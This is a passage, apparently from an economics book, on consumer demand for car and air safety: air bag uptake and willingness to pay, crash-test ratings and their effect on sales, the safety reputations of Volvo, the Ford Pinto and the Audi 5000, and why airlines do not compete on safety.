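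Any advantage that air bags gave American carmakers over Japanese ones lasted about two years. In the 1990 model year, a third of the cars that American makers sold in the US had air bags, compared with 6% of Japanese makers' cars. By 1992 the Japanese makers were ahead, with 54% to the Americans' 49.5%.

Abeles also compared sales of car models before and after air bags became standard on them. Across the 195 cases, annual sales rose by an average of about 1,000 cars per model, while across all models and years they fell by an average of about 2,250. The changes had a standard deviation of about 18,400 cars, and makers may have added air bags when they were improving a model in other ways. Abeles calls the results suggestive, though they do make it unlikely that the extra cost drove many buyers away.

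### What buyers would pay

Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, argue that car makers offered air bags because customers were willing to pay for them. They explain the spread of air bags by two market forces, consumers' willingness to pay and how readily car makers responded to it. Their estimates of average willingness to pay for a driver's air bag, as Abeles reports them, were:

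| Model year | Average willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| 1991 | $331 |
| 1992 | $393 |
| 1993 | $505 |
| 1994 | $512 |

Mannering and Winston attribute the increase to people hearing from the media and friends how air bags had performed in actual use. If they are right, buyers' beliefs about air bags changed, while their concern for safety may have stayed the same. Chrysler was featuring real crashes in its advertising in the same period, so the effects of news and marketing are hard to separate.

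Waters reports in *Overblown* that their analysis implies a value of a statistical life of $3.0 million. A driver's air bag cuts the risk of death by about 1 in 5,000 over ten years, so a rough check gives a similar figure of $512 ÷ (1/5,000), or $2.6 million.

These amounts were enough to make air bags profitable if car makers produced them in large numbers. Another set of NHTSA teardown studies, from 1992, put the retail cost of a driver's air bag between $226 and $308 at 300,000 units a year. The average buyer of a 1991 car would have paid slightly more, $331. But that would not have covered the cost of an air bag made in a small production run, which was $815.

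### What the used-car market showed

Mannering and Winston found that willingness to pay for air bags was rising, while the 2012 version of a study by Rohlfs and colleagues, published in a journal in 2015, found that the premium for a driver's air bag on a used car fell from year to year. Both findings can be true because Mannering and Winston estimated an average over all buyers, whereas the used-car premium had to fall to attract less eager buyers.

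The amounts are harder to reconcile. Rohlfs and colleagues estimated what buyers at three points in the range would pay for a driver's air bag, in 2010 dollars:

| Position among buyers | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| 25th percentile | −$1,146 to +$386 |
| Median | $1,126 to $3,952 |
| 75th percentile | $1,881 to $8,117 |

If Mannering and Winston's figure of $512 for 1994 is in that year's prices, it equals about $750 in 2010 dollars, well below the median in the table.

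The higher figures warrant caution. The premium of $2,000 to $8,000 for 1991 comes from extending a straight line back from later data, because the two sets of used-car prices begin in 1993 and 1997. When the economists averaged prices over all their years of data, they saw no jump at the model year in which a car gained its air bag. Their method also assumes that demand stayed about the same while supply grew, which would be partly wrong if Mannering and Winston are right that demand was growing in the early 1990s.

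Buyers also seem to have misjudged how much protection they were getting. A passenger's air bag prevented about 4 deaths per million cars a year, a fifth as many as a driver's, partly because the passenger seat is often empty. Yet the estimated premium for one in 1991 was $4,351 to $7,700, at least as high as the premium for a driver's air bag.

### Was there a market failure?

Economists say a market fails when sales that would benefit both buyer and seller don't happen, for example because buyers don't know what a product is worth. Mannering and Winston conclude that the air bag market worked efficiently, and they doubt that safety regulation added much.

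The used-car estimates partly support this. More than half of buyers valued a driver's air bag at more than its 1992 production cost, which was about $350 to $480 in 2010 dollars, so car makers could have sold them one at a profit without a law. The same estimates suggest that roughly a quarter of buyers would have gone without an air bag if the law had not required one.

Requiring air bags helped the buyers who distrusted them only if that distrust was mistaken. Some buyers had good reason for it. Waters cites NHTSA figures from 1996 showing that children in cars with two air bags were more likely to die in frontal crashes than children in comparable cars with none. Adults who always wore a belt also had less to gain from air bags. NHTSA estimated that a lap and shoulder belt cut a driver's risk of death by 45%, and that adding an air bag raised this to 50%. A requirement could still protect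 unbelted drivers who wrongly thought air bags were useless.

### The effect of a coming mandate

The Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of December 1991 ended the choice between air bags and automatic belts. It required air bags for the driver and front passenger in 95% of each maker's cars built from September 1996, and in all cars built from September 1997. The requirement took effect slightly later for light trucks.

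Car makers adopted air bags well before these deadlines. Detroit's three large companies sold nearly two million cars with air bags in 1990, when they could have met the 1984 rule with $40 belts. This is the best evidence for Mannering and Winston's view, since the rule does not explain why a company would choose the more expensive device.

However, the rule changed the alternative to an air bag. In 1974 a GM customer could turn down the air bag and keep an ordinary belt. By 1990 the alternative was often an automatic belt, which got in the way whenever the driver entered or left the car. Many Americans hated these belts, and Abeles suggests that some people chose an air bag mainly to avoid them. A buyer would therefore have paid more for an air bag in 1990 than in 1974, even with the same opinion of air bags.

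A company that expects a mandate also gives up less by acting early, because it will have to redesign its steering wheels and dashboards within a few years anyway and is only spending the money sooner. The 1984 rule also helped to assure suppliers of a large market, which brought down the cost of each air bag. The crashes that persuaded the public required air-bag cars on the road, and the government helped put them there by buying more than 5,000 air-bag Tempos for its own use. The industry people Abeles interviewed all thought regulation had come before consumer demand.

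Sales outside the United States give some idea of demand for air bags without an American mandate. Mercedes-Benz was selling driver's air bags in Europe by the early 1980s. By 1984, 17% of German buyers of its expensive S-class had chosen one.

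## Published crash tests and what they did to car sales

Buyers could order an air bag as an option, but they could not look up how well a car's frame would hold up in a crash. Published crash-test ratings, which score how well a car protects its occupants in a standard test, gave buyers some of that information for free. The ratings also help economists, because a car's rating can change without any change to the car.

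### How a crash becomes a score

In 1972 Congress told NHTSA to give consumers information comparing how well cars protect people. The agency set up the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) in 1978 and published its first results for 1979 models. A bad score does not stop a maker from selling the car. In the early 1990s NHTSA was crashing about 37 models a year into a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour. According to the GAO, the audit office of Congress, NHTSA picks cars that it expects to sell well or that have new structures or better safety equipment.

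Instruments inside the crash dummies record what happens to each part of the body. For the head, engineers calculate the head injury criterion:

HIC = duration × (average acceleration)^2.5

Testers measure the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity (g) and use the stretch of the crash, up to 15 milliseconds long, that gives the highest score. A head that slows at a steady 60 g for 15 milliseconds scores about 420. At 80 g it scores about 860, so increasing the force by a third roughly doubles the score.

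NHTSA then converts the readings into a chance of serious injury. Suppose a driver has an 8% chance of a serious head injury and a 10% chance of a serious chest injury. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one such injury is 1 − (0.92 × 0.90), or about 17%. When NHTSA introduced stars in 1994, a chance of 10% or less earned five stars and 11% to 20% earned four, so this car would have received four. In 2011 the agency raised its standards, adding more injury measures, a smaller dummy and a sideways crash into a pole.

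The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded nonprofit, has published its own crash-test ratings since 1995. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) describes its side-impact test. A barrier weighing 1,500 kilograms hits a parked car at 31 miles per hour, and engineers measure how close the pillar between the doors comes to the center line of the driver's seat. A gap of 12.5 centimeters or more is rated "good", and a gap of 12.4 is rated "acceptable". The head, neck, torso and pelvis each get a grade too, set by the worst reading for that part of the body. IIHS adds up demerits to grade the whole test. Cars with high enough grades across its tests win a Top Safety Pick award.

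Euro NCAP also awards up to five stars. It began in 1997 with backing from European governments, motoring groups and consumer groups. From 2009 its overall rating combined scores for protecting adults, children and pedestrians with a score for driver-assistance equipment. A car needed a minimum score in each of the four areas to get five stars, so a strong body could not make up for poor protection of pedestrians.

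American buyers see crash-test scores on websites, in car reviews and in carmakers' advertisements. In *Shopping for Safety* (1996), a committee of the National Academies recommended a safety label on every new car. In 2005, Congress required a label with crash-test results, according to Public Citizen's *Support for Consumer Information on Vehicle Crash Performance*.

The committee also warned that testers crashed only one car of each model, so nobody knew how much a score would vary if the test were repeated. The frontal scores also don't account for a car's weight. Driving a car into a fixed barrier simulates a collision with another car of the same weight, and NHTSA tells buyers to compare overall scores only between cars of the same class and within 250 pounds of each other. A small car with five stars can protect its driver less well than a large pickup with four.

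### Whether ratings change what people buy

McCarthy (1990), in *Consumer Demand for Vehicle Safety*, combined data on cars with a national survey of households that had bought new cars. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose a car with a better crashworthiness index. As in the hedonic price studies, part of this effect may be due to other qualities that safer cars share.

Publicity alone does not always have an effect. NBC's *Dateline* broadcasts of IIHS crash tests affected neither market shares nor share prices, even though the ratings correlated with injury claims within each class of car.

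The best recent evidence comes from changes in the rules for the IIHS award. In 2018, for example, IIHS began to require acceptable headlights, so the same car, with good crash results and poor headlights, could have won the award in 2017 and missed it in 2018. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, used these rule changes to separate the effect of the award from that of the car's quality. They studied about 5.3 million new cars registered in Texas between 2014 and 2019, holding constant each model's grade on every test.

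They found that the award raised a model's sales by about 11%, enough to take a typical model from 0.6% of the market to nearly 0.67%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost nothing to about 25%. As a check, they applied the rules of earlier years to each car and found no effect on current sales, as one would expect if the award itself was responsible.

Makers and dealers advertise their awards, so some of the 11% probably comes from marketing. A firm calculating what an award is worth to it would have to subtract the cost of that advertising. Lower list prices are an unlikely explanation, because makers publish their prices before IIHS announces the awards.

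The evidence on NHTSA's star ratings is weaker. Duong and Scott write that cars with five stars sold 8% to 9% more, a result that was not statistically significant, but their table shows increases of 12% or more, most of them marked as significant. A comparison of cars just above and just below the five-star cutoff found an increase of 12% to 14%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

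Liu and colleagues used monthly US sales from 2013 to 2017 and found a larger effect. In the simpler of their two models, an award raised a car's sales by roughly 36% at a given price. They did not use the rule changes to isolate the award's effect, so this figure may include the effect of other improvements that came with a better score. The 11% estimate is probably more accurate.

Buyers seem to look only at the award. When Liu and colleagues added a car's average grade on the separate crash tests to their model, the grade had no measurable effect on sales. People with more education responded more strongly to the award, and people in rural areas responded less strongly. Award-winning cars also attracted careful drivers, whose driving made them about 22% less likely to die.

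Relying on a single award leads some buyers to choose a less safe car. A car that barely passes every test wins the award, while one that does very well on most tests but narrowly fails another does not, even if it is safer overall. Liu and colleagues simulated replacing the award with a precise score based on each car's predicted death rate, and some award winners lost as much as half their sales. When the simulation also let prices adjust, makers cut prices by about 10% on cars that were much less safe than buyers had believed. This is the closest these studies come to measuring an effect on prices, but the figure comes from a model of the market rather than from actual prices.

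### The small-overlap test of 2012

By 2012 nearly every new car earned a good grade on IIHS's original frontal test, in which 40% of the car's front hits a barrier. But people were still dying in frontal crashes, often when only a corner of the car struck a tree, a pole or another vehicle. So IIHS introduced the small-overlap test, in which a quarter of the front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The impact largely misses the parts of the frame that carmakers had designed to absorb a collision.

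IIHS published the first results of its small overlap frontal crash test on August 14, 2012. Only two of the 11 luxury and near-luxury cars it tested earned a good grade, and the Volvo S60 held up best. Television reports reached an estimated audience of 204 million. Cicchino (2012) reported in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* that US sales of the S60 were 41% higher in the week after the announcement than in the week before, and that US sales of all Volvos were 18% higher.

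The week before was a slow one, however. The 156 dealers who gave figures for four weeks reported these sales:

| Week in 2012 | S60 | Other Volvos | S60's share of Volvo sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–August 4 | 317 | 729 | 30% |
| August 5–11 | 261 | 537 | 33% |
| August 12–18 (results published) | 329 | 493 | 40% |
| August 19–25 | 369 | 575 | 39% |

Sales of the S60 rose by 21% between the first two weeks and the last two, but sales of other Volvos fell by 16% and Volvo's total sales fell by 4%. The S60's jump in share suggests that the test result attracted buyers. Some of them might otherwise have bought a different Volvo, in which case the company gained fewer sales than the S60 did. Month-end selling in late July may also have inflated the first week's sales.

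The following May, IIHS published results for 13 small SUVs. The Subaru Forester did well and the Jeep Patriot got the lowest grade. Cicchino (2013), in *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales*, found that Forester sales rose 14% from the week before the announcement to the week after. The later week included the start of a holiday weekend, when many dealers hold sales, and sales of Subaru's other models rose 9%. If Forester sales had risen by the same 9%, the 261 dealers would have sold about 65 fewer Foresters.

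Sales of the Patriot fell by only 2%, from 426 to 419. Just 5% of Jeep dealers said that any customer had mentioned second thoughts because of crash tests. Only 38% of Jeep dealers had known about the Patriot's bad grade, while 93% of Subaru dealers knew about the Forester's good one. Dealers have an incentive to tell customers about good results but not bad ones, so a good score may reach more buyers.

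Adrian Lund, the president of IIHS, concluded in the institute's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* that "safety sells." But IIHS paid for both surveys and wants carmakers to care about its tests. The sales figures also stop within two weeks of the announcements, so they can't show whether the extra sales lasted or whether people who already planned to buy bought sooner.

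### How car makers respond

Weak sales of badly rated cars would be only part of the burden that crash tests put on carmakers, who can see a test coming and redesign their cars to avoid a bad score. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014), a conference paper, looked at the start of IIHS's frontal tests in 1995. Significantly more models than usual had a major redesign that year. Among designs from before 1995, newer ones did no better in the test than older ones, but results improved steadily from 1995 on. The approaching air-bag deadlines may explain some of the redesigns, but not why results began to improve only in 1995.

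The paper credits the trend with a 10% fall in driver deaths in head-on collisions between 1991 and 2011, and values the improvement at more than $500 per vehicle. It also finds that cars with good ratings became more common on the road, which could mean that buyers sought them out or that makers built more of them.

Carmakers also design for the cutoffs between grades. Liu and colleagues plotted the side-test measurements and found cars clustered near those cutoffs. An extra centimeter of space beyond a cutoff costs money but doesn't improve the published grade. The small-overlap test led to a cruder form of designing to the test. In 2016 IIHS tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side grades, and only one would have earned a good grade there too. The institute added a passenger-side test in 2017, and from 2019 a car needed at least an acceptable grade on it to win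 the award.

The potential profit explains why carmakers worked to have their cars recognized as safe. Liu and colleagues estimated that this recognition would add about $48 million to the profit from a typical model over its first two years on sale, and between $17 million and $128 million for the middle half of models. These figures come from their model of demand and exclude the fixed cost of redesign, so redesigning some cars would cost more than it earned.

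A driver in a car with a good small-overlap grade is 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than one in a car with a poor grade, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Across all types of crash, the difference is 6%, as Collision Repair's *Small Overlap, Big Difference* reports.

### India's ratings and market shares

India started its own crash-test program, Bharat NCAP, in October 2023. Carmakers enter their cars voluntarily, and each car gets separate star ratings for protecting adults and children. Indian buyers had already seen a decade of scores from Global NCAP, a British charity.

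Market share in India seems to have shifted toward carmakers with high crash-test ratings. In December 2018, Tata's Nexon became the first Indian-made car to earn five stars from Global NCAP. Tata's share of the passenger-vehicle market then rose from about 5% in the year to March 2020 to about 14% three years later. The share of Mahindra, which also promoted its five-star cars, rose from about 7% to about 13% by the year to March 2025. Maruti Suzuki, whose small cars often scored badly, fell from about half the market to about 41%.

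The timing fits less well with the idea that crash ratings raised Tata's sales. Tata's market share slipped in the first full year after the Nexon's result and again, to about 13%, after Bharat NCAP began giving Tata's cars five stars. Mahindra, with similar ratings, gained share in the same period. Maruti's Wagon R got one star from Global NCAP in 2023 and was still India's best-selling car in each of the next two financial years.

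The shifts have other explanations. Indian buyers were moving from small cars, where Maruti was strongest, to SUVs, which Tata and Mahindra specialized in. Maruti stopped making diesel cars in 2020, and Tata took an early lead in electric ones. Safety ratings may have helped Tata and Mahindra, but the market shares don't show by how much. Maruti evidently valued the ratings, since it promoted its Dzire sedan as a five-star car from late 2024.

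### When nearly every car gets the top score

Most cars NHTSA tests now earn four or five stars. The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* calls the rating "a mere participation trophy". But cars have improved. For the 30th anniversary of its program, IIHS crashed a 1996 Chevrolet Blazer and a 2026 one at 40 miles per hour. Auto Dealer Today reports that the driver of the new car would probably have walked away with bruises, while the driver of the old one could have died.

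A top safety score gives a car less of an advantage over its rivals as more of them earn it. Suppose ten equally popular models each have 10% of the market, and a top score makes a car 12% more attractive to buyers. The first model to earn it rises to about 11.1% of the market. Once all ten have it, each is back at 10%, and every maker has paid for the improvements. The score no longer raises a model's share, but a model that loses it falls to about 9%.

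IIHS keeps its award scarce by changing the rules. For 2025 it put more emphasis on protecting people in the back seat, and no minivan won, according to ConsumerAffairs' *IIHS Safety Tests and Awards*. Each change gives carmakers a new chance to stand out but adds to their engineering costs.

NHTSA has moved more slowly. In late 2024 it announced ratings for pedestrian protection and for more driver-assistance features, starting with 2026 models, but it later postponed them by a year (NHTSA 2025). Claims Journal (2025) reports that a group representing nearly all major car makers had complained that the agency had not published its pedestrian test procedures. The complaint may have been fair, but makers whose cars already had five stars also had little to gain from a harder test. Tesla had more to gain, since NHTSA announced that a later version of the 2026 Model Y was the first vehicle to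 pass its new driver-assistance tests. Tesla would keep that advantage only until other makers passed them too.

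## Car makers' reputations for safety: Volvo, Ford and Audi

Many buyers never look up a crash-test score but still have an idea of which makes are safe. Volvo, a Swedish car maker, has been known for safety for decades. The Ford Pinto became known as dangerous in the 1970s, as did the Audi 5000 in the 1980s, and their sales records give some idea of what a bad reputation costs a car maker. Neither car was as dangerous as its reputation suggested, though both had design faults.

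### Volvo's three-point belt

In 1957 Volvo began fitting its cars with anchor points for a diagonal belt across the chest. The buckle sat at rib height and could injure the organs beneath it in a crash. According to Volvo Cars, a relative of Gunnar Engellau, the company's president, died in a road accident partly because of the shortcomings of such belts. In 1958 Engellau hired Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab, and asked him to design a better belt.

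Bohlin's belt crossed the chest and the hips, and the two straps met at a low anchor beside the seat. A driver could fasten it with one hand. The straps formed a V instead of the Y used in earlier three-point belts, and this kept the load on the ribcage and pelvis and stopped the belt from shifting in a crash.

Volvo applied for a patent on its seat belt in August 1958 and made the belt standard in the Nordic countries in 1959. Most of Ford's customers had turned down optional belts in 1956, but Volvo's customers had to take them. Many Volvo customers were skeptical at first. Volvo then ran sled tests of all the belts on the market, found that its own protected people best, and introduced it in the United States in 1963.

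Volvo also let every other car maker use the patent, giving up the chance to be the only company with the best belt. Its lead in Sweden was short, because by 1961 more than three-quarters of new cars there had safety belts, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an account by the German patent office (DPMA). In the United States, Volvo's lead lasted until the government required belts in every new car later in the 1960s.

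Volvo kept the credit for the three-point seat belt. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* repeats an estimate that the belt has saved at least a million people. In 2009 Volvo Cars put the number at "many hundreds of thousands". Most of those people must have been riding in other companies' cars, so neither figure shows that Volvos were safer than their rivals.

Volvo went on adding safety equipment. Bohlin helped set up teams that investigated real accidents, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*. Head restraints became standard in 1970, after Engellau's wife Margit, a physiotherapist, kept seeing patients with suspected whiplash. In the 1970s Bohlin started work on side-impact protection, which Volvo later patented. Volvo's dealers seem to have valued comfort at least as much as safety. In 1965 their association gave the Volvo seat an award for being the feature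 that had done most for sales the year before.

Volvo still tells the story of the belt 67 years later. Volvo Cars' *Safety is in our DNA* goes from Bohlin's invention to the electric EX90 and ES90, and elsewhere the company writes of "our very own world-famous safety belt". Every car maker now fits a belt like Bohlin's, so the belt itself is no longer a reason to choose a Volvo, but the story may still attract buyers if it persuades them that Volvo takes more care over the parts of a car they can't judge.

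### What Volvo's reputation earned

Volvo has remained a small car maker. Volvo Cars sold a record 763,389 cars in 2024, roughly 1% of the cars sold worldwide, and its sales have fallen since.

| Period | Cars sold | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 710,000 | down 7% |
| January–March 2026 | 153,316 | down 11% |
| June–August 2026 | 148,239 | down 7.4% |
| September–November 2026 | 150,919 | down 17% |

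Volvo Cars blamed its fall in sales in the summer of 2026 on tougher competition and a weak economy in China, and on lower American demand for electric and plug-in hybrid cars. The autumn decline had similar causes, according to *Volvo Cars'ın küresel satışları Çin ve ABD'deki zayıf talebin etkisiyle yüzde 17*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. A reputation for safety doesn't help much against a local rival with a cheaper electric car, particularly if that car also has a five-star safety rating.

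Volvo's reputation for safety may have helped it charge more. Its 2024 revenue was 400.2 billion Swedish kronor, or about 524,000 kronor (roughly $50,000) per car, including parts and services. But Volvo sells well-equipped premium cars, and its revenue doesn't show how much of the price buyers pay for safety rather than size, comfort or design.

High prices haven't guaranteed high profits either. Volvo Cars' operating profit fell from 5.6% of revenue in 2024, or about 29,000 kronor per car, to 0.1% in 2025, or about 500 kronor per car, according to the company's figures. Its reputation for safety can hardly have changed enough in a year to explain the fall.

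After the Volvo S60 did best in the 2012 small-overlap crash test, its sales rose while those of other Volvos fell. One possible reason is that people already believed Volvos were safe, so the result mainly helped them choose among Volvos. A maker with a weaker reputation for safety might have gained more from the same score.

A reputation for safety can also attract careful drivers, as the IIHS award does. A low death rate for a Volvo would therefore be partly due to its owners' careful driving, and a reckless driver who buys one should not expect a risk that low.

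Volvo also lost its independence despite its reputation for safety. Ford bought its car business in 1999 and sold it in 2010 to Geely, a Chinese car maker that still holds a majority of the shares.

### The Ford Pinto: sales

Ford introduced the Pinto, a cheap subcompact, in September 1970. Its fuel tank sat between the rear axle and the bumper, as in most small American cars of the time, with little structure around it to absorb an impact. A car hitting the Pinto from behind could rupture the tank and start a fire.

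*Pinto Madness*, published in Mother Jones in August 1977, called the Ford Pinto a firetrap and blamed its design for 500 to 900 burn deaths. The magazine wrote that Ford had put off inexpensive improvements for eight years because an internal cost-benefit analysis showed they would not pay. In February 1978 a California jury awarded about $128 million over a crash that killed a Pinto's driver and badly burned a 13-year-old passenger, but the judge cut the punitive damages from $125 million to $3.5 million. Ford recalled 1.5 million cars that June but still disputed the regulator's finding of a defect, according to a company letter that Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety later sent to NHTSA. In September an Indiana grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers, and a trial jury acquitted the company in 1980.

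Pinto production shows how much of this reached the showroom:

| Model year | Pintos built | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 544,209 | Record year |
| 1975 | 223,763 | |
| 1976 | 290,132 | |
| 1977 | 225,097 | *Pinto Madness* appears at the end of the model year |
| 1978 | 188,899 | Jury award and recall |
| 1979 | 199,018 | Indictment |
| 1980 | 185,054 | Acquittal, and the Pinto's last year |

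Pinto production fell most in 1975, by 59%, two years before the scandal. Mother Jones wrote that Ford was making half a million Pintos a year, but production had last been that high in 1974. It fell 16% in the year after the article and then rose 5%, even though Ford was under indictment. The yearly figures understate the worst months. *Together Again in the Headlines* (Winter, 2000) reports that monthly sales of new 1978 Pintos were at one point down as much as 45% on the year before.

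Fear was probably only one reason for the 16% fall. The Pinto was eight years old by then, and Ford had just begun selling a smaller car, the Fiesta. Consumer Guide's *1979 Ford Pinto* concludes that shoppers soon lost interest in the story. Ford's advertising that year mentioned a "Redesigned Fuel System" but didn't give the reason for the redesign.

### The Ford Pinto: deaths

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, compiled NHTSA's death rates for small cars in a 1991 article on the myth of the Pinto case. Automobile and American Life's *The Ford Pinto* (2016) reprints them. The figures are deaths per million cars on the road:

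| Car | 1975 | 1976 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC Gremlin | 274 | 315 | 295 |
| Chevrolet Vega | 288 | 310 | 299 |
| Ford Pinto | 298 | 322 | 310 |
| Toyota Corolla | 333 | 293 | 313 |
| Datsun 510 | 294 | 340 | 317 |
| Volkswagen Beetle | 378 | 370 | 374 |
| Datsun 1200/210 | 392 | 418 | 405 |

The Pinto's average was about 7% below that of the other six cars. This makes it hard to argue that the Pinto was much more dangerous than a typical small car. The table doesn't show that it was safer, because differences between drivers could account for a gap of this size.

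The table is consistent with the Pinto's fire problem because fires caused few of the deaths. About two million Pintos were on the road, so a rate of 310 per million means about 620 deaths a year. NHTSA counted 27 deaths in rear-end crashes with fire between 1970 and the middle of 1977, or about four a year, and some of those people might have died even without the fire. Schwartz found that the Pinto did somewhat worse than other subcompacts in this narrow category. A better tank would have saved some lives but barely changed the car's overall death rate.

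The Beetle's death rate was 64 per million a year higher than the Pinto's, a difference at least 20 times the Pinto's rate of deaths in rear-end fires. Unless this difference was due to how Beetle owners drove, a buyer who chose a Beetle for fear of Pinto fires would have taken on a much larger risk than the one they avoided.

Ford had changed the Pinto's fuel system for the 1977 model year, before the article appeared, so the people who refused to buy a new Pinto in 1978 were avoiding a car that Ford had already altered. Older Pintos still had the original tank, and their owners had to wait for the recall.

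Much of the Pinto's bad reputation comes from a cost-benefit analysis that Ford wrote in 1973 to oppose a proposed federal rule. The analysis covered fires after rollovers in cars and light trucks of every make, not the Pinto's tank. Ford put the cost of the changes the rule would require at $137 million and the benefit at $49.5 million, counting 180 deaths and 180 serious injuries avoided each year. It took its dollar values for deaths and injuries from NHTSA.

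Even with injuries excluded, the changes would have cost about $760,000 per life saved ($137 million divided by 180 lives), or roughly $5.5 million in today's prices. That is well below the $14.2 million per life that the US Department of Transportation now uses, so the changes would be justified by current standards, even on Ford's own numbers.

### The Audi 5000

The Audi 5000, a German luxury sedan, sold well until drivers began to report that it raced off by itself when they shifted out of "park". The 5000 received most of the publicity, although NHTSA had similar complaints about almost every make. According to Time, the reports allegedly involved more than 1,300 accidents and five deaths. If ordinary crashes killed only 100 people a year per million Audis, they would have killed about seven people a year among the cars Audi sold in 1985 alone.

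The television program *60 Minutes* took up the accusations in November 1986. Schweinsberg (2010), in *History Indicates High-Profile Defects Don't Always Sink Sales*, gives Audi's US sales of all models:

| Year | Audi's US sales | Change from 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 74,241 | |
| 1986 | 59,797 | down 19% |
| 1987 | 41,322 | down 44% |
| 1989 | 21,225 | down 71% |
| Early 1990s | about 12,000 a year | down 84% |

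Audi's sales were already falling before the broadcast. In late December 1986 the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported sales of 56,009 cars for the year to date, down 17.3% from 67,718. Subtracting these figures from the full-year totals leaves 3,788 cars for the end of 1986 and 6,523 for the end of 1985, a drop of 42%. The broadcast probably made the decline much worse.

Owners lost money too. The Los Angeles Times found Washington-area owners trading in mint-condition 1985 models for as little as $7,500, about half their value before the bad news. Even a buyer who thought the car was safe had a reason to avoid it, because it would be hard to sell later.

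In January 1989 the government published the results of its investigation in *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (Pollard and Sussman, 1989). The investigators studied ten models, interviewed drivers and tested engines, brakes and cruise controls. They found nothing that could produce full power without opening the throttle and then leave no trace. Failed brakes leave physical evidence, and only a handful of the thousands of cars had any. They concluded that in the vast majority of cases, drivers had most probably pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake.

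The report only partly vindicated Audi, although Schweinsberg writes that it vindicated the company. A fault in the idle control of some Audi 5000s could make the car lurch forward at up to 0.3 g for up to two seconds, enough to reach about 13 miles per hour from a standstill. That is far short of full power, but it could startle a driver into hitting the wrong pedal. All the cars with high complaint rates that the engineers measured also had pedals that were easy to confuse, for instance because they were close together or felt alike. Cars retrofitted with a shift-lock, which makes the driver press the brake before putting the car in gear, drew fewer complaints. So driver error was the likely cause, but a different design would have made the error less common.

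A few people still reject the finding. One of them, Belt (2025), argues in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause* that the finding is wrong and questions NHTSA's brake tests. The National Academies note that NHTSA later based its criteria for recognizing wrong-pedal cases on the 1989 report.

Audi's sales did not recover after the report cleared the car of the main charge. They reached a 12-year low in the year it came out, then fell by almost half in the early 1990s. Some of this decline had nothing to do with safety. Sales of European cars in the United States fell every year from 1986 to 1993, and Schweinsberg attributes part of that to a recession and a new tax on cars costing more than $30,000. Neither explains the 44% of its sales that Audi had already lost by 1987.

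Sullivan (1990), in *Measuring Image Spillovers in Umbrella-Branded Products*, found that the safety allegations against the Audi 5000 also reduced demand for Audi's other models. A shared brand name can also help sales. Sullivan found that a new Jaguar model increased demand for other Jaguars. Volvo has benefited from its shared name for decades, but it would also have more to lose than most makers if one of its cars turned out to be dangerous.

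### How quickly reputations change

Volvo built its reputation for safety over decades, introducing new equipment every few years. Audi lost nearly half its American sales in two years. According to Winter, Audi took ten years to recover, but Schweinsberg's figures imply that it took longer, since sales reached a record of over 74,000 in 1985 and did not pass 40,000 again until 1998.

Some scandals do less harm. In 2000 regulators linked 88 deaths to Firestone tires, most of them fitted to Ford Explorers. The Explorer was still the best-selling SUV in the United States in 2001, with 415,921 sold. In a poll that Winter cites, 61% of people blamed the tire maker and 6.5% blamed Ford. General Motors' total sales rose throughout a controversy from 1992 to 1994 over fuel-tank fires in its pickups, although sales of the pickups themselves may have fallen.

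Death tolls don't explain these differences. Audi suffered much more than Ford did over the Explorer, though the alleged death toll was far lower. Audi had no supplier to take the blame, and it answered complaints by blaming its customers' driving, which was mostly correct but probably annoyed them. It also sold expensive cars, whose buyers could easily choose a Mercedes or a BMW instead. Pinto buyers wanted a cheap car and had fewer alternatives, some of which had higher death rates at the time.

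## Airline passengers: why safety is not advertised and what crashes do to bookings

Airlines usually recover from a crash within a few months, whereas Audi took more than a decade to win back the American customers it lost in the 1980s. Airlines also don't advertise their safety, although few products frighten customers as much as air travel. The economist Ian Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, finds this puzzling, because in theory airlines would make more money if some offered more safety than others and charged for it. But large airlines in the same part of the world usually have safety records that statisticians can't tell apart.

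### The case for selling different levels of safety

In Savage's model, two airlines fly the same route with the same schedule and the same comforts. One is safer and charges more. Each passenger puts a dollar value, θ (theta), on the harm of being in a crash. If every crash kills everyone on board, θ is the passenger's value of a statistical life. A passenger has no preference between the airlines when θ equals the price gap divided by the safety gap:

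θ = (higher fare − lower fare) ÷ (higher risk − lower risk)

Suppose one flight in 10 million crashes on the safer airline and one in 2 million on the riskier one, a gap of 4 in 10 million. If the safer airline charges $5 more, only passengers who value a statistical life at more than $12.5 million ($5 ÷ 0.0000004) will choose it.

Both airlines can profit from this. If they were equally safe, each would undercut the other until fares just covered costs. Suppose instead that a seat costs the safer airline $103 and the riskier one $100, and that passengers' values are spread evenly between $5 million and $20 million. In the model, the safer airline then charges $106.67 and the riskier one $102.33. The safer airline carries 61% of the passengers and earns $3.67 on each, while its rival earns $2.33.

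If one airline is safer than another, the riskier one will lose money unless the most cautious passengers value safety about twice as much as the least cautious. Savage expects that tastes vary enough, since some people cycle without helmets and drive on worn tires while others don't, but knows of no survey that measured this variation among air passengers.

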